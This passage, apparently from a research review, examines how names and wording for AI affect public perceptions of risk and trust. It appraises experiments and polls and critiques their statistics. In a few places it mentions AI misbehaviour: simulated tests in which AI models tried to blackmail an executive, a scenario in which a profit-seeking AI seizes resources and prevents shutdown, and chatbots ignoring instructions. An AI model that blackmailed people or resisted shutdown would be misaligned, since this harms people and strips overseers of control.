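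Song and Schwarz's amusement-park result had a different problem, because all of their hard-to-pronounce ride names were longer than the easy ones. Bahník and Vranka showed 950 people a selection from 206 ride names and found that the hard ones seemed riskier, but pronunciation made no difference once they accounted for length. The longest names, at 13 letters, scored about 0.7 points higher for risk than the shortest, at six. When they tested Song and Schwarz's six names, the original effect did not appear.

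It would be unwise, then, to predict that the public will fear an AI system because its name is hard to say. The failed replications also affect how researchers should test names for AI. An experiment that compares "AGI" with "superintelligence" can show whether the names have different effects, which may be all a pollster wants to know, but not why, because the names differ in length, familiarity and meaning. Testing whether playful names in general reduce fear requires many playful names, for the same reason that Bahník and Vranka needed 50 new additives.

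### Jargon

A technical name may make people less interested rather than more worried. In *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement*, Hillary Shulman and colleagues (2020) gave people short texts about technologies such as self-driving cars and surgical robots, written either with jargon or in ordinary words. People who read the jargon found the texts harder to process, reported less interest in science and felt less knowledgeable about it. Defining the terms did not solve the problem.

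People can lose interest in a risk without feeling safe from it. Someone who sees the unexplained abbreviation "AGI" in a survey may decide that the subject is for experts and answer "don't know". They may also rank it low among problems for the government to address, without having formed any view of how dangerous it is. If definitions work as poorly in surveys as they did in Shulman's texts, defining AGI carefully may make the answers easier to interpret but leave respondents just as uninterested.

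Song and Schwarz's theory implies that an unfamiliar name raises perceived risk, while Shulman's results suggest that it makes people pay less attention. Both could happen at once. People would then rate AGI as fairly dangerous when a pollster asked, but rarely think about it otherwise.

### What people infer from a name

People also treat names as evidence. Bahník asked a separate group whether they would expect something with a familiar name to be more or less dangerous than others of its kind, on a scale from 1 (less dangerous) to 6 (more dangerous). The answers depended on the kind of thing:

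| Kind of thing | Expected danger if the name is familiar |
|---|---|
| Scientist | 1.89 |
| Medicine | 2.31 |
| Nuclear power plant | 3.51 |
| Poison | 4.64 |
| Serial killer | 5.11 |

These expectations make sense, because a medicine often becomes well known for working and a serial killer for killing many people. Nuclear power plants, perhaps the closest thing on the list to AI, fell almost exactly in the middle of the scale, so it is unclear whether a familiar name would make AI seem safer or more dangerous. People also may not apply these expectations when they judge particular names. One of Bahník and Vranka's early studies suggested that easy names might seem more dangerous for some kinds of thing, but their later studies did not find this reversal.

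More obviously, people may infer a thing's abilities from the meaning of its name. In *Why are we giving up on plain "superintelligence" so quickly?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant points out that Superman is in a different category from the strongest human, not just slightly stronger. The commenter thinks "superintelligence" suggests a similar gap. People who hear the word that way would probably expect a superintelligence to do things no human could, and they may worry more unless they also expect its owners to keep it under control.

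A name might change perceived risk by changing what people think the machine can do, even if the name is easy to spell and doesn't provoke strong feelings. Researchers can easily test this by asking people about the machine's abilities, and they have run experiments of this kind on the names of existing AI systems.

People can also draw conclusions about the person who chose the name. A scientist who warns of "superintelligence" sounds serious, but one who warns of "super duper AI" may sound as though she is joking or talking to children. Her listeners could reasonably conclude that she isn't very worried, so they needn't be either.

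### Why the effect may be small

Song and Schwarz used invented names because, with real products, they could not have separated the effect of a familiar name from what people already knew. They therefore studied the conditions in which a name should matter most, since the students had nothing else to go on. The public knows much more about AI than the students knew about these invented products. Someone who uses a chatbot every day, or who has lost work to one, already has beliefs and feelings about AI that a different word in a survey question may hardly affect. In a third of trials in the Oregon experiment, even a full paragraph about a technology's risks or benefits did not change people's rating of that same quality.

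The wording of a question should matter less when people already know the name. Most people have heard a lot about "AI" but may have no settled view of "AGI", so their answers about AGI could depend more on how the question introduces it. Repetition may also make a dramatic name less striking. The first advertisement for a "superintelligent" assistant might startle people, but the hundredth probably won't, particularly if the assistant still makes simple mistakes.

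Outside a survey, people also hear names alongside competing messages. A news article about superintelligence may quote one person who expects it to cure diseases, another who expects it to kill everyone and a third who thinks it is nonsense. These claims affect how readers feel, as the name does. Efendic and colleagues gave 192 of their British participants information about both risks and benefits, but excluded them from the analysis because the mixture made it impossible to test the link between the two ratings. Their main results therefore describe people who had just read one side of the case, which is not how most people learn about AI.

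#### Dismissal as science fiction

An alarming name may also backfire. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI's future at Cambridge University, says super-AI is difficult to explain to politicians and the public. He thinks talk of it provokes an instant "immune reaction" because "it sounds like science fiction" (Barfield, 2025, *Startups and academics clash*). He takes the possibility of super-AI seriously and compares it to a chance that aliens will arrive by 2030, for which he thinks people would at least do some planning.

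Other writers share this reaction or expect it from readers. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* groups superintelligence with "wild sci-fi stories" about AI enslaving humanity. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction for non-specialists, answers the objection that the idea sounds a lot like science fiction before any other. The objection is evidently common enough for writers to prepare for it, but these examples don't show how many people share it or whether a different name would prevent it.

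Ó hÉigeartaigh was talking about the whole subject, not just the word. A politician who hears that "advanced AI" might escape human control and kill everyone may think of a film just as quickly. The resemblance could even help, if the historian Thomas Haigh is right that films make warnings about artificial intelligence easier to understand. A film can help a listener picture the disaster and also give the same listener a reason to think it won't happen.

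### What this means for three names

Suppose a survey describes a future AI system in the same words to everybody and asks how worried they are that it will cause serious harm. It calls the system "AGI" for one group, "superintelligence" for another and "super duper AI" for a third. Equivalence framing gives no clear prediction here, because none of the names turns a gain into a loss. The other mechanisms suggest different results:

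| Mechanism | "AGI" | "superintelligence" | "super duper AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling | Little effect if the letters mean nothing to people | More worry if it sounds ominous, less if it sounds exciting | Less worry if it sounds friendly or silly |
| Ease of reading | More worry, because it is unfamiliar | More worry, because it is long | Less worry, because the words are easy |
| Jargon | Less interest and more "don't know" answers | Some loss of interest | Little effect |
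| Inferred ability | Little effect on people who don't know what it stands for | Greater capability, and probably more worry | Greater capability if people take "super" literally |
| Dismissal | Some, among people who associate it with hype | Harm seems less likely because it sounds like science fiction | Harm seems less likely because it sounds like a joke |

The predictions about ease of reading deserve the least weight, because the fluency effect failed with new names. The predictions about inferred ability are more convincing, since most respondents know the ordinary meaning of "super". But the joking name, "super duper AI", could raise or lower perceived risk. People who take it as a description would expect a more powerful machine than "AI" suggests, which could increase fear, while the danger would seem trivial to people who take it as a joke.

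The joke seems more likely to have the stronger effect, because a respondent who notices it has an easy reason not to take "super" literally. Good humour may also make people rely more on their feelings. Efendic and colleagues found that perceived risk and perceived benefit were more strongly linked among people in a pleasant mood, but they measured mood without trying to change it, and few of their participants felt bad.

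The prediction that "super duper AI" would reduce worry is untested. A good survey would compare it with at least two other names: "super AI", which suggests extra power without the joke, and "teeny-weeny AI", which is also a joke but suggests very little power. If people worried less about "super duper AI" than about "super AI", the playful tone would probably be the reason. If they worried more about it than about "teeny-weeny AI", the suggestion of power would probably matter too. The survey should also use separate questions for capability and worry.

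## Experiments that rename or redescribe existing AI systems

Several research teams have varied the names or descriptions of existing AI systems and measured how people's views changed. They tested ordinary names such as "algorithm" and "computer program", not grand or joking ones. In general, the names affected what kind of machine people pictured and, in some settings, how much they trusted it. There is less evidence that wording changes people's wider views about AI or what they want done about it.

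### Ten names for decision-making software

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, ran the most detailed of these experiments. They studied public reactions to software that makes decisions or helps people make them, for example by sorting job applications or predicting whether an offender will commit another crime. Researchers in this field call such software an algorithm, AI or a robot, depending on the paper, and often tell participants little else about it. Langer and colleagues suspected that the choice of word caused some of the disagreements between these papers.

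For their first study they recruited 397 adults, mostly in the United Kingdom, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant saw one of ten terms, so only about 40 people saw any given term. They rated statements such as "'the term' is controllable by humans", with their own term filled in, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers combined the ratings into scores for six properties, five of which bear on how people might judge the risks:

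| Term | Competence | Controllability | Humanlike qualities | Complexity | Familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 4.23 | 4.22 | 1.65 | 3.25 | 4.34 |
| Computer program | 4.10 | 3.91 | 1.76 | 3.51 | 3.80 |
| Artificial intelligence | 4.01 | 3.52 | 2.39 | 3.76 | 2.98 |
| Technical system | 3.88 | 3.78 | 1.74 | 3.60 | 3.54 |
| Robot | 3.85 | 3.93 | 1.90 | 3.82 | 2.54 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 3.69 | 1.97 | 3.66 | 3.26 |
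| Automated system | 3.71 | 3.64 | 1.82 | 3.19 | 3.46 |
| Machine learning | 3.69 | 3.38 | 2.09 | 3.79 | 2.79 |
| Decision support system | 3.45 | 3.37 | 2.33 | 3.24 | 2.55 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.44 | 3.43 | 1.93 | 3.68 | 2.29 |

The competence score covers statements about great capabilities, flexibility and results as good as a human expert's. "Artificial intelligence" scored significantly higher on it than half of the other terms, but not higher than "computer" or "computer program". People did think AI was harder to control than a computer program and more humanlike, by which the researchers meant having things like intentions, free will and emotions. But AI's score of 2.39 for humanlike qualities is below the midpoint of the scale, so people were more inclined to deny that AI has a mind than to believe it.

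Familiarity does not fully explain these differences. Across the ten averages, more familiar terms tended to seem more controllable, with a correlation of about 0.75. But "robot" scored higher for control than "artificial intelligence" despite being less familiar. People may find it easier to imagine switching off a machine they can picture. "Robot" scored 3.46 for tangibility, the sixth property, against 2.89 for "artificial intelligence".

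The choice of term accounted for 44% of the variation in familiarity and 36% of the variation in tangibility. It had less influence on the properties that matter more for perceived risk: 18% for competence, 14% each for controllability and humanlike qualities, and 11% for complexity. These are still substantial effects for a word or two. But they are not purely effects of the label, because the participants had no other information and may have had different things in mind. Somebody who rates "a computer" probably thinks of the one on her desk, while somebody who rates "artificial intelligence" may think of a film.

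Langer and colleagues also asked whether the software could do 13 tasks better or worse than a human, from forecasting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. The term used for the software made no detectable difference. On a five-point scale, the estimates for the other nine terms lay between 0.14 points below "artificial intelligence" and 0.04 above it, with standard errors of about 0.14. The task mattered far more, with ratings for diagnosing mental illness 1.7 points lower than those for recognising faces.

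This is puzzling because the terms did affect perceived general competence. The researchers suggest that when people compare software with a human, they may treat every term as "not a human" and ignore the differences between them. A name like "artificial intelligence" may also create a general impression of ability without changing how well people expect the system to do a particular job. On either explanation, an experimenter who asks about capability in only one way could miss an effect of the name or exaggerate it.

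Neither the six properties nor the 13 tasks measured how frightened people were. Langer and colleagues also gave participants an established questionnaire on negative attitudes towards robots, replacing "robot" with the assigned term. This comes closer to measuring worry, but they left the results out of the paper and offered them on request.

### The same decision under six names

The second study gave its 622 participants more context. Langer and colleagues used two short stories from an experiment that Min Kyung Lee published in 2018. In one, Chris works in a factory, and a system uses data on past breakdowns to decide which machine part he should check. In the other, he works in a customer service centre, and a system evaluates his performance from the content and tone of his calls.

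Each participant read one story in which the decision-maker was either a human manager or one of six kinds of system. All versions stated that the decision-maker acted autonomously, without human intervention. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how fair the decision was to Chris and how much they trusted the decision-maker to do the job well. Between 40 and 48 people read each version.

| Decision-maker | Evaluating Chris: fairness | Evaluating Chris: trust | Assigning work: fairness | Assigning work: trust |
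|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 5.80 | 4.61 | 5.96 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.05 | 3.67 | 5.56 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 3.06 | 5.73 | 4.73 |
| Automated system | 3.41 | 2.77 | 5.89 | 4.86 |
| Robot | 3.38 | 3.04 | 5.67 | 5.14 |
| Computer program | 3.15 | 2.66 | 5.91 | 5.28 |
| Artificial intelligence | 3.00 | 2.48 | 5.62 | 4.94 |

The story kept the system's actions the same under every label, so these differences are closer to a true label effect. When the system evaluated Chris's performance, "artificial intelligence" had the lowest scores for both fairness and trust. After adjustment for participants' interest in technology, estimated trust was 1.13 points higher for a "sophisticated statistical model" than for "artificial intelligence" (95% interval about 0.6 to 1.7). That is nearly one standard deviation, and the gap between the two labels' average trust scores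 is more than half the gap between AI and a human manager.

The other differences are less certain. In the evaluation story, people also thought an algorithm was fairer than AI, and they trusted algorithms and robots more than AI. These results passed the usual 5% threshold, but the researchers made 15 comparisons, testing five terms against "artificial intelligence" on three outcomes. If we divide the threshold by 15 to allow for this, only the advantages of the statistical model remain significant.

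That advantage depended on the task. When the system assigned factory work, the term "statistical model" received the lowest scores, although scores differed much less between terms. Langer and colleagues tentatively suggest that people examine a name more closely when they are uneasy about what the system is doing. Few people object to a machine that schedules maintenance, so they have little reason to ask what kind it is. Another possible explanation is that the fairness scores for assigning work were already close to 6 out of 7 whatever the name, which left less room for a favourable name to raise them.

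"Sophisticated statistical model" is the closest of the tested terms to "applied statistics", the name that Ted Chiang proposed. In the first study, it made a system seem less competent and less humanlike than "artificial intelligence" did, as critics of AI hype would hope. In the second, it also made people more willing to let the system judge an employee, which critics who want the public to be more sceptical of automated decisions might not welcome. The comparison is somewhat imperfect because "sophisticated" is a compliment, and none of the other terms included one.

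The evidence here also gives little support to the historian Thomas Haigh's suspicion that the name "artificial intelligence" makes people too trusting. But he was thinking of customers who believe a chatbot's invented facts, which is different from trusting a machine to judge a colleague.

Ratings of procedural justice, a third outcome, did not vary with the name. Langer and colleagues measured it with seven questions and suggest that averaging several answers may cancel out the effects of a name. The content of the questions may explain the result better. Some were about whether Chris could appeal against the decision or express his views. Nothing in the stories indicated that he could do either, and calling the system an algorithm instead of AI would not change that.

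#### Could the name explain why studies disagree?

Lee called her system an "algorithm" and found that people trusted it less than a manager to evaluate workers but about as much to assign work. Langer and colleagues confirmed the first finding under every name they tested. For assigning work, trust in the system was not significantly lower than trust in a manager when it was called a "computer program" or a "robot", but was significantly lower under the other four names. The researchers concluded that whether they confirmed or contradicted Lee's result could have depended on the term they chose.

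This overstates the case. Lee had also used the name "algorithm", yet it was one of the four names that produced a different result from hers, so something other than the name must have caused the disagreement. Two results can also fall on opposite sides of a significance threshold without differing much. Average trust in assigning work was 5.14 for "robot" and 4.94 for "artificial intelligence". With about 45 people in each group, a gap of 0.2 points could easily be chance.

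The effect of a name is hard to predict across studies. Lee found that people preferred a human manager to an algorithm for hiring, while Frank Marcinkowski and colleagues found in 2020 that people preferred an "AI technology" to humans for deciding university admissions. If the names were responsible, "AI" would have a more favourable effect than "algorithm", but Langer and colleagues found the reverse when they had a system evaluate Chris. The results may also differ because job applicants and university applicants want different things. Langer and colleagues accept that no term leads to better evaluations everywhere, and that the task matters more than the name.

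They also point out that all their evidence comes from what people reported in English on a website. The participants did not have to act on a system's advice or live with its decisions.

### Computers, robots and anxiety

Ragot, Martin and Michaud–Redon (2020), working in France, studied a more direct measure of fear in *Effect of wordings on public perception toward Artificial Intelligence*. They collected words related to AI from the answers of 705 participants, then examined how such terms affected anxiety about AI among 552 participants. They found that wording had an effect, and that people viewed computers more favourably than robots or "new technologies".

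This partly fits what Langer and colleagues found. "Computer" was the most familiar term in their survey, and computers seemed easiest to control, so it makes sense that they bother people less. The two studies agree less well about robots, which seemed easier to control than AI in Langer and colleagues' survey. People can evidently think a robot is controllable and still feel uneasy about it. Unlike a program on a screen, a robot can also injure someone by hitting them, which is a reason to be more anxious about robots whatever they are called.

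So the experiment is evidence that different terms for the technology can provoke different amounts of anxiety, but not necessarily that renaming a machine makes it more frightening.

### What Americans think the names cover

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans to test how far people think these names refer to different things. They published the results in 2019 for GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. They randomly gave each respondent one of four terms, "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics", and asked which of ten applications use that technology. The applications included Google Search, Facebook's photo tagging, driverless cars and industrial robots.

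The term people saw made a statistically significant difference to their choices for nine of the ten applications, even after Zhang and Dafoe tightened the threshold to allow for ten tests. The differences were clearest for industrial robots and Google Search. Social robots, which interact with people, were the only application for which the terms made no detectable difference. After adjusting for how long people took over the survey, those who saw "automation" picked about one more application than those who saw "AI", and those who saw "robotics" picked about half an application fewer.

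Some of the people who saw "robotics" did not select items containing the word "robots". Zhang and Dafoe found that this was linked to signs of inattention, such as finishing the survey unusually quickly. People who don't notice a word can't react to it, so in any experiment on names, having many inattentive respondents will make the effect of a name look smaller than it is among people who read the question.

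Elsewhere in the survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked whether people agreed that "AI", "AI and robots" or "robots" are technologies that require careful management, varying the name used. On a scale from −2 (totally disagree) to 2 (totally agree), the average was 1.49 for "AI". It was 0.03 points lower for "AI and robots" and 0.09 points lower for "robots", and neither difference was statistically significant. The 95% interval for "robots" runs from about 0.19 points lower to 0.01 higher, which is consistent with a small effect but not a large one.

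The share of people who answered "don't know" did not differ significantly between the names either. It was 11% for "AI", 13% for "AI and robots" and 10% for "robots". Technical names may discourage people from answering, but these names were ordinary, so the result is weak evidence of how people would respond to an abbreviation like "AGI".

On the policy question, about 82% of Americans agreed that the technologies need careful management and only 6% disagreed, which left little room for a more alarming name to increase agreement. A question that made people choose between, for example, stricter rules and cheaper products might have been more sensitive to the name. The survey suggests that a name can change what people think a technology includes while hardly affecting their answer to a broad question about controlling it.

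### Humanlike wording

A writer can also change how people see a system without renaming it. Many critics object to saying that AI "thinks", "knows" or "decides" because they expect such language to exaggerate what the technology can do. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether this language changes people's views.

The researchers gave participants seven or eight pages of news articles, company explainers and similar material. Half of the main sample read about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and the other half read about recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. Each text on either subject had two versions, one that described the systems in humanlike terms and one that used plainer language. For example, some participants read that nobody understands how the models "think and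 make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

The researchers replaced verbs that people associate with human activity, such as "craft", with less human ones, such as "produce". They also rewrote sentences in which AI acts by itself so that people use it as a tool instead. For example, "AI is crafting content" would become a sentence about people using AI to produce content. The names of the technologies hardly changed, although "recommendation system" became "recommender system" in the humanlike version, so the experiment mainly tested the language around the names.

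Hou and colleagues recruited Americans without a background in computing between January and May 2026. After they removed people who did badly on a reading test, 718 remained in the four main groups. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans will lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, whether safety testing works, and whether its effect on society is good or bad.

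The comparison between the two versions is a difference of differences:

effect of humanlike wording = (change after the humanlike text) − (change after the plain text)

Suppose, in an invented example, that concern about losing control rose by 0.3 points after people read the humanlike text and by 0.2 points after they read the plain one. The estimated effect of the wording would be the difference, 0.1 points. Subtracting removes any change that both texts caused, for instance because reading about AI for half an hour makes people think harder about it.

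To interpret the result, Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

BF₀₁ = probability of the data if there is no effect ÷ probability of the data if there is an effect

A value of 5 means the data are five times as probable if the wording has no effect as they are if it has one. A value close to 1 means the data do not favour either hypothesis. The measure is useful because an ordinary significance test cannot show that an effect is absent. The value depends on how large the researchers assume any effect would be, so they repeated the analysis for each technology assuming smaller and larger effects, and got broadly the same results.

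With language models and recommendation systems combined, the data favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and were inconclusive on whether AI will match human teachers. The evidence was weaker for language models alone. The data favoured no effect on seven outcomes and were inconclusive on five, including loss of human control, the question closest to catastrophic risk. There was weak evidence of an effect on the opinion about teachers, but one weak result out of 13 is roughly what chance might produce. For recommendation systems alone, the data favoured no effect on ten outcomes, including loss of control.

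The reading test may have made the two main groups slightly less comparable. The researchers began with 200 people in each, then excluded 38 of those who read the plain text about language models but only 25 of those who read the humanlike one. The difference may be due to chance. But if the plain text was harder to follow, the people who remained in that group were slightly more careful readers than those in the other.

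#### A text about AI's dangers

A finding of no change could mean that no text can change people's views in one sitting. To test this, Hou and colleagues gave a fifth group of 97 people articles about severe dangers. These included a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a news story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and a report of simulated tests in which AI models tried to blackmail an executive.

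After reading these articles, participants had a less favourable view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The data were about 147,000 times as probable if views of AI's effect on society had changed as if they had not, and about 37 times as probable for confidence in safety testing. These numbers measure the strength of the evidence, not how much people's views changed, so the first one doesn't mean that the articles turned most readers against AI.

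The data favoured no change in how much responsibility people assigned to users and developers, or in their overall expectations about human workers. The result on loss of control was inconclusive, which is surprising because people had read several pages on how AI might seek power. The questions about control differed before and after the reading, to avoid repetition, and this may have obscured any change.

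The result on safety testing has the same weakness, which matters more here because the researchers did report a change. If the second set of questions invited more sceptical answers, confidence would appear to fall even if nobody had changed their mind. The question about AI's effect on society was the same both times, so that result is firmer. In each case, though, the researchers compared the same people before and after, without a control group for the danger articles. Participants may also have guessed how the researchers expected their answers to change.

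The danger articles still show that a single session was long enough to change some answers. But they changed the facts and arguments people read, not just the style, so they don't show how strong the effect of humanlike wording would need to be for the experiment to detect it. Other studies have tested shorter and longer messages that change facts and arguments.

#### Whether readers copy the language

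Participants also described a picture of a conversation with a chatbot, once before and once after reading. To test whether humanlike language spreads from writers to readers, Hou and colleagues used a language model to count humanlike phrases in the descriptions, and checked its work by hand. For the texts about language models, the evidence was strongly against such a spread. The data were about 18 times as probable if the two versions had the same effect as if their effects differed. For recommendation systems, the result was inconclusive.

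People used more humanlike phrases after reading the danger articles. The researchers call the evidence for this strong but report a Bayes factor of only 2.7. Elsewhere in the same analysis, they call a factor of 2.9 weak, which is the more usual reading.

#### Trust in humanlike products

An earlier experiment on trust had a similar result. In 2024, Nanna Inie and colleagues tested descriptions of AI products with and without humanlike language, and Hou and colleagues report that the language did not affect trust overall. Inie's results did not rule out effects for particular products or wordings. One of her co-authors was the linguist Emily Bender, one of the best-known critics of humanlike language about AI, so a wish to defend such language probably doesn't explain the finding.

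Hou and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by John Dorsch and Ophelia Deroy, who labelled AI in cars as either "trustworthy", a word people normally use for each other, or "reliable". The choice of label made no overall difference to how participants judged the product.

These findings don't address critics' other objections to humanlike language, such as that it is inaccurate. A sentence saying that a chatbot "believes" something may mislead readers even if it doesn't change their opinion of AI. Hou and colleagues also note that a single-session study cannot show how reading such sentences every day for years affects people.

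### Five definitions of AI

Another way to redescribe AI is to define it. The FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that advises charities and campaigners on communication, wanted a definition that would stop people thinking of AI as a conscious being. Its researchers tried five versions in a pilot survey of 250 people (*Framing the Social Implications of AI*, 2026).

All five definitions described AI as something that finds patterns or connections in large amounts of data. Three contained only this description, with small differences in wording. The fourth added that AI cannot make meaning or predictions as humans can, and the fifth added that it lacks humans' awareness or consciousness. Participants rated nine statements about AI, such as "AI can develop a consciousness", then read one of the definitions and rated the statements again.

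Participants' understanding of AI improved on average, and 21% said it had changed. The researchers preferred two of the definitions: a short one that calls AI "a computer process" for identifying patterns in data, and the one that says AI is not conscious. People who read these were more likely to recognise that AI detects patterns and less likely to think it is sentient.

Some improvement was to be expected, because one of the nine statements was that AI searches for patterns in data, and every participant had just read something very similar. The pilot also had no group that answered the questions twice without reading a definition, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions a second time. People may also have given the answer that the definition seemed to suggest. With about 50 people per definition, the comparison between the five definitions was not very precise.

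The researchers did not ask whether people felt safer or more worried, and defining AI as not conscious could have either effect. It might calm someone who fears that machines will come to hate us, but alarm someone who had assumed that a system deciding on her medical treatment understood what it was doing. The institute wanted the definition partly to make people think about biased data and who controls AI, so reassuring the public was not its aim.

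The larger surveys that followed had a better design. In the first, with 1,557 American adults, some people read only a definition, while a control group read no message. The questions covered support for eight policies, including strict rules on data and a federal department of AI. However, the institute's methods supplement charts results for longer messages, not for the definitions alone. Two messages about the people who design, test and run AI reduced agreement that AI does not need humans by roughly 4% and 6% compared with the control group, though one of these differences was only marginally significant. Both messages began with the definition that denies AI consciousness, so the effect of the definition cannot be separated from that of the paragraphs after it.

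FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI*, published in August 2026, built on the research and advised communicators to define AI as a process that finds patterns in data and uses them to make predictions or support decisions. It also advised them to avoid metaphors that imply AI thinks, decides or knows things on its own. The pattern-finding part of the definition resembles the five definitions in the pilot, but none of those mentioned using patterns to make predictions or support decisions.

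Hou and colleagues' results do not necessarily contradict the institute's advice on metaphors. They asked about jobs, control and responsibility, whereas the institute's main concern was whether people think AI has a mind. Somebody could stop believing that a chatbot is conscious and still expect it to take her job. The two sets of findings conflict only if beliefs about consciousness drive those other opinions, which neither team tested.

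### Why the results differ

Names had the clearest effects on how people described the technology itself, such as how familiar it was, whether they could picture it, or which products used it. Judgements about a particular decision, such as whether it was fair to Chris, changed under some names and in one setting. Opinions about AI as a whole, including how carefully to manage it and whether it will replace doctors, hardly changed. This pattern makes sense because people can infer more from a name about what a technology is than about what a government should do with it.

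The effect of a name probably also depends on how much else people know about the system. Participants in Langer and colleagues' first study saw only a term, and those in the second read a few sentences. The researchers expect a name to matter less when people also know, for example, that a system has made accurate predictions in 95% of cases. Hou and colleagues' participants had read several pages about how the technology works, and wording made little difference to them. This fits the idea but can't confirm it, because Hou's team mostly changed the language around the name. A direct test would give two names to the same system and vary how much information came with them.

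Sample size may explain part of the contrast. Langer and colleagues had about 45 people per group, which gives 80% power only for effects of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. They could expect to detect only large differences between two names within one story, and the significant differences they found are likely to be overestimates. Zhang and Dafoe had roughly 670 people for each name in their policy question, enough to detect effects of about 0.15 standard deviations. Hou and colleagues had enough people to detect effects of about 0.2 when they combined their two technologies. Both of these larger experiments still found little effect.

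The systems also differed. Many people are uncomfortable with a system that judges workers by their tone of voice, so calling it "statistical" can relieve some of that discomfort, whereas few people are uncomfortable with film recommendations to begin with. Names may also matter more for products that can kill their users, such as driver-assistance systems in cars, and for machines nobody has seen, such as future AI.

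#### The year of the fieldwork

The public has also gained experience with chatbots since the earlier studies. Langer and colleagues, Ragot and colleagues, and Zhang and Dafoe all published before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. FrameWorks published its pilot in 2026 but ran it before its main surveys, which began in 2022. Most people in these studies had probably never talked to a chatbot that could write an essay. By contrast, 89% of Hou and colleagues' participants in 2026 had used a chatbot, and about 41% used AI systems frequently or very frequently.

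More experience with AI could make its name less important, but the meaning of the names has probably changed too. In Langer and colleagues' first study, "artificial intelligence" scored 2.98 for familiarity, far below "computer program". That gap has probably narrowed, since AI now means the assistant on their phone to many people.

It is harder to guess what has happened to the gap in perceived control. Regular users know that a chatbot stops when they close the window, but they may have watched one ignore their instructions or make things up, which people seldom see a spreadsheet do. To find out, researchers would need to test Langer and colleagues' ten terms on a new sample, add a question about worry, and publish its results.

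## Tests and polls of names for advanced AI

Names may matter more for AI that nobody has built yet than for existing software, but the evidence about names for such AI is weaker. A campaign group compared several alarming names, and one randomised study varied how much people read about superintelligence. Most of the other evidence comes from polls that asked everyone the same question.

### Alternatives to "godlike AI"

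In mid-2023 the Campaign for AI Safety, which wanted a moratorium on large-scale AI development, looked for a better phrase than Ian Hogarth's "God-like AI". It had already found that the phrase was poorly received, especially by older people. It then tested alternatives, scoring them on how concerned they made people and how "agreeable" people found them, which presumably means how readily people accepted a statement containing the phrase.

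| Phrase | Concern, compared with "godlike AI" | Agreement, compared with "godlike AI" |
|---|---|---|
| "uncontrollable AI" | Higher | Lower |
| "killer AI" | Higher | Lower |
| "superintelligent AI species" | Lower | Higher |
| "AI that is smarter than us like we're smarter than 2-year-olds" | Lower | Higher |

No phrase with a similar meaning beat "godlike AI" on both measures. The campaign concluded that it was a decent working term, particularly for younger audiences.

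The trade-off makes sense, because the two most worrying phrases contain an accusation. Someone who doubts that AI will kill anyone has to accept the word "killer" before considering what the campaigner wants them to do about it. A campaigner who says "uncontrollable" likewise assumes what they still have to prove, so both phrases change the message as well as the name. The comparison with two-year-olds is a short definition. It conveys an enormous gap in ability, but adults mostly look after two-year-olds, which may be why it worried people less. The result for "superintelligent AI species" is more surprising, since a rival species sounds threatening.

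Which kind of phrase works better depends on what the campaigner needs. Suppose, using invented figures, that 40% of people accept a statement about "killer AI" and half of those are worried enough to sign a petition, so 20% of the audience signs. If 70% accept a statement about a "superintelligent AI species" and 30% of those sign, 21% of the audience signs. The two phrases do about equally well, but a tester who measured only concern would have chosen the first, and one who measured only agreement would have chosen the second.

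The campaign's update gives the direction of each difference but no sample size, percentages or question wording, so readers cannot tell which differences are larger than chance would produce. This matters most for its oddest finding, that "godlike AI" did better than "God-like AI". The two names differ only by a capital letter and a hyphen, so a real gap between them would be an almost pure label effect. Perhaps the capital letter makes people think of religion, but if the groups were small, such a gap would often appear by chance.

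The campaign was also looking for a slogan and was paying for billboards in San Francisco at the time. That probably affected how it defined success more than which phrase won, since it had no obvious reason to care whether the phrase had a hyphen.

### Where superintelligence ranks among other worries

In a study that Travis M. published for the website Clearer Thinking, 403 participants rated 16 concerns about AI, in random order, from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). For each concern, 200 people read a one-sentence definition, and the other 203 read the same sentence followed by a longer description with examples.

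The short definition described superintelligence as a hypothetical scenario in which an AI drastically surpasses human abilities in every domain and gains the power to shape civilisation, perhaps harmfully. Readers of the longer, much more vivid version were asked to imagine a billion AIs working together, each smarter than the smartest human. It explained how a machine told to make as much money as possible might take over the planet's resources and stop anyone from switching it off, and it closed with the possible end of all life on earth.

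Averaged over the 16 concerns, the longer descriptions raised concern by 0.14 points, which was not statistically significant. Travis M. concludes that the extra information made no difference. That is too strong, as the standard methods for comparing two groups show. For a difference of 0.14 to miss the 5% threshold, its standard error must be at least

0.14 ÷ 1.96 ≈ 0.071

The 95% interval must then extend at least as far as

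0.14 + 1.96 × 0.071 ≈ 0.28

The data are consistent with an increase of more than a quarter of a point. The study had 80% power to detect a true effect of about 0.20 points (2.8 × 0.071), so it would often miss a smaller one. Averaging over 16 concerns could also hide a larger effect on concern about superintelligence alone.

Still, several paragraphs about disasters moved answers by only about 3.5% of their scale. A much smaller change to a question had a larger effect. When Travis M. asked the same people how concerned they were about AI's effects on society, rather than on their own lives, the average answer rose by 0.52 points, or about 10% of its scale.

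Superintelligence ranked 13th of the 16 concerns, above only low-quality AI content, relationships with AI and the possible suffering of AI systems. Misinformation came first, followed by scams and authoritarian control. The exact rank means little because the uncertainty intervals of many neighbouring concerns overlapped, but superintelligence was more clearly below the top three. Its average rating was still above 2 ("somewhat concerned").

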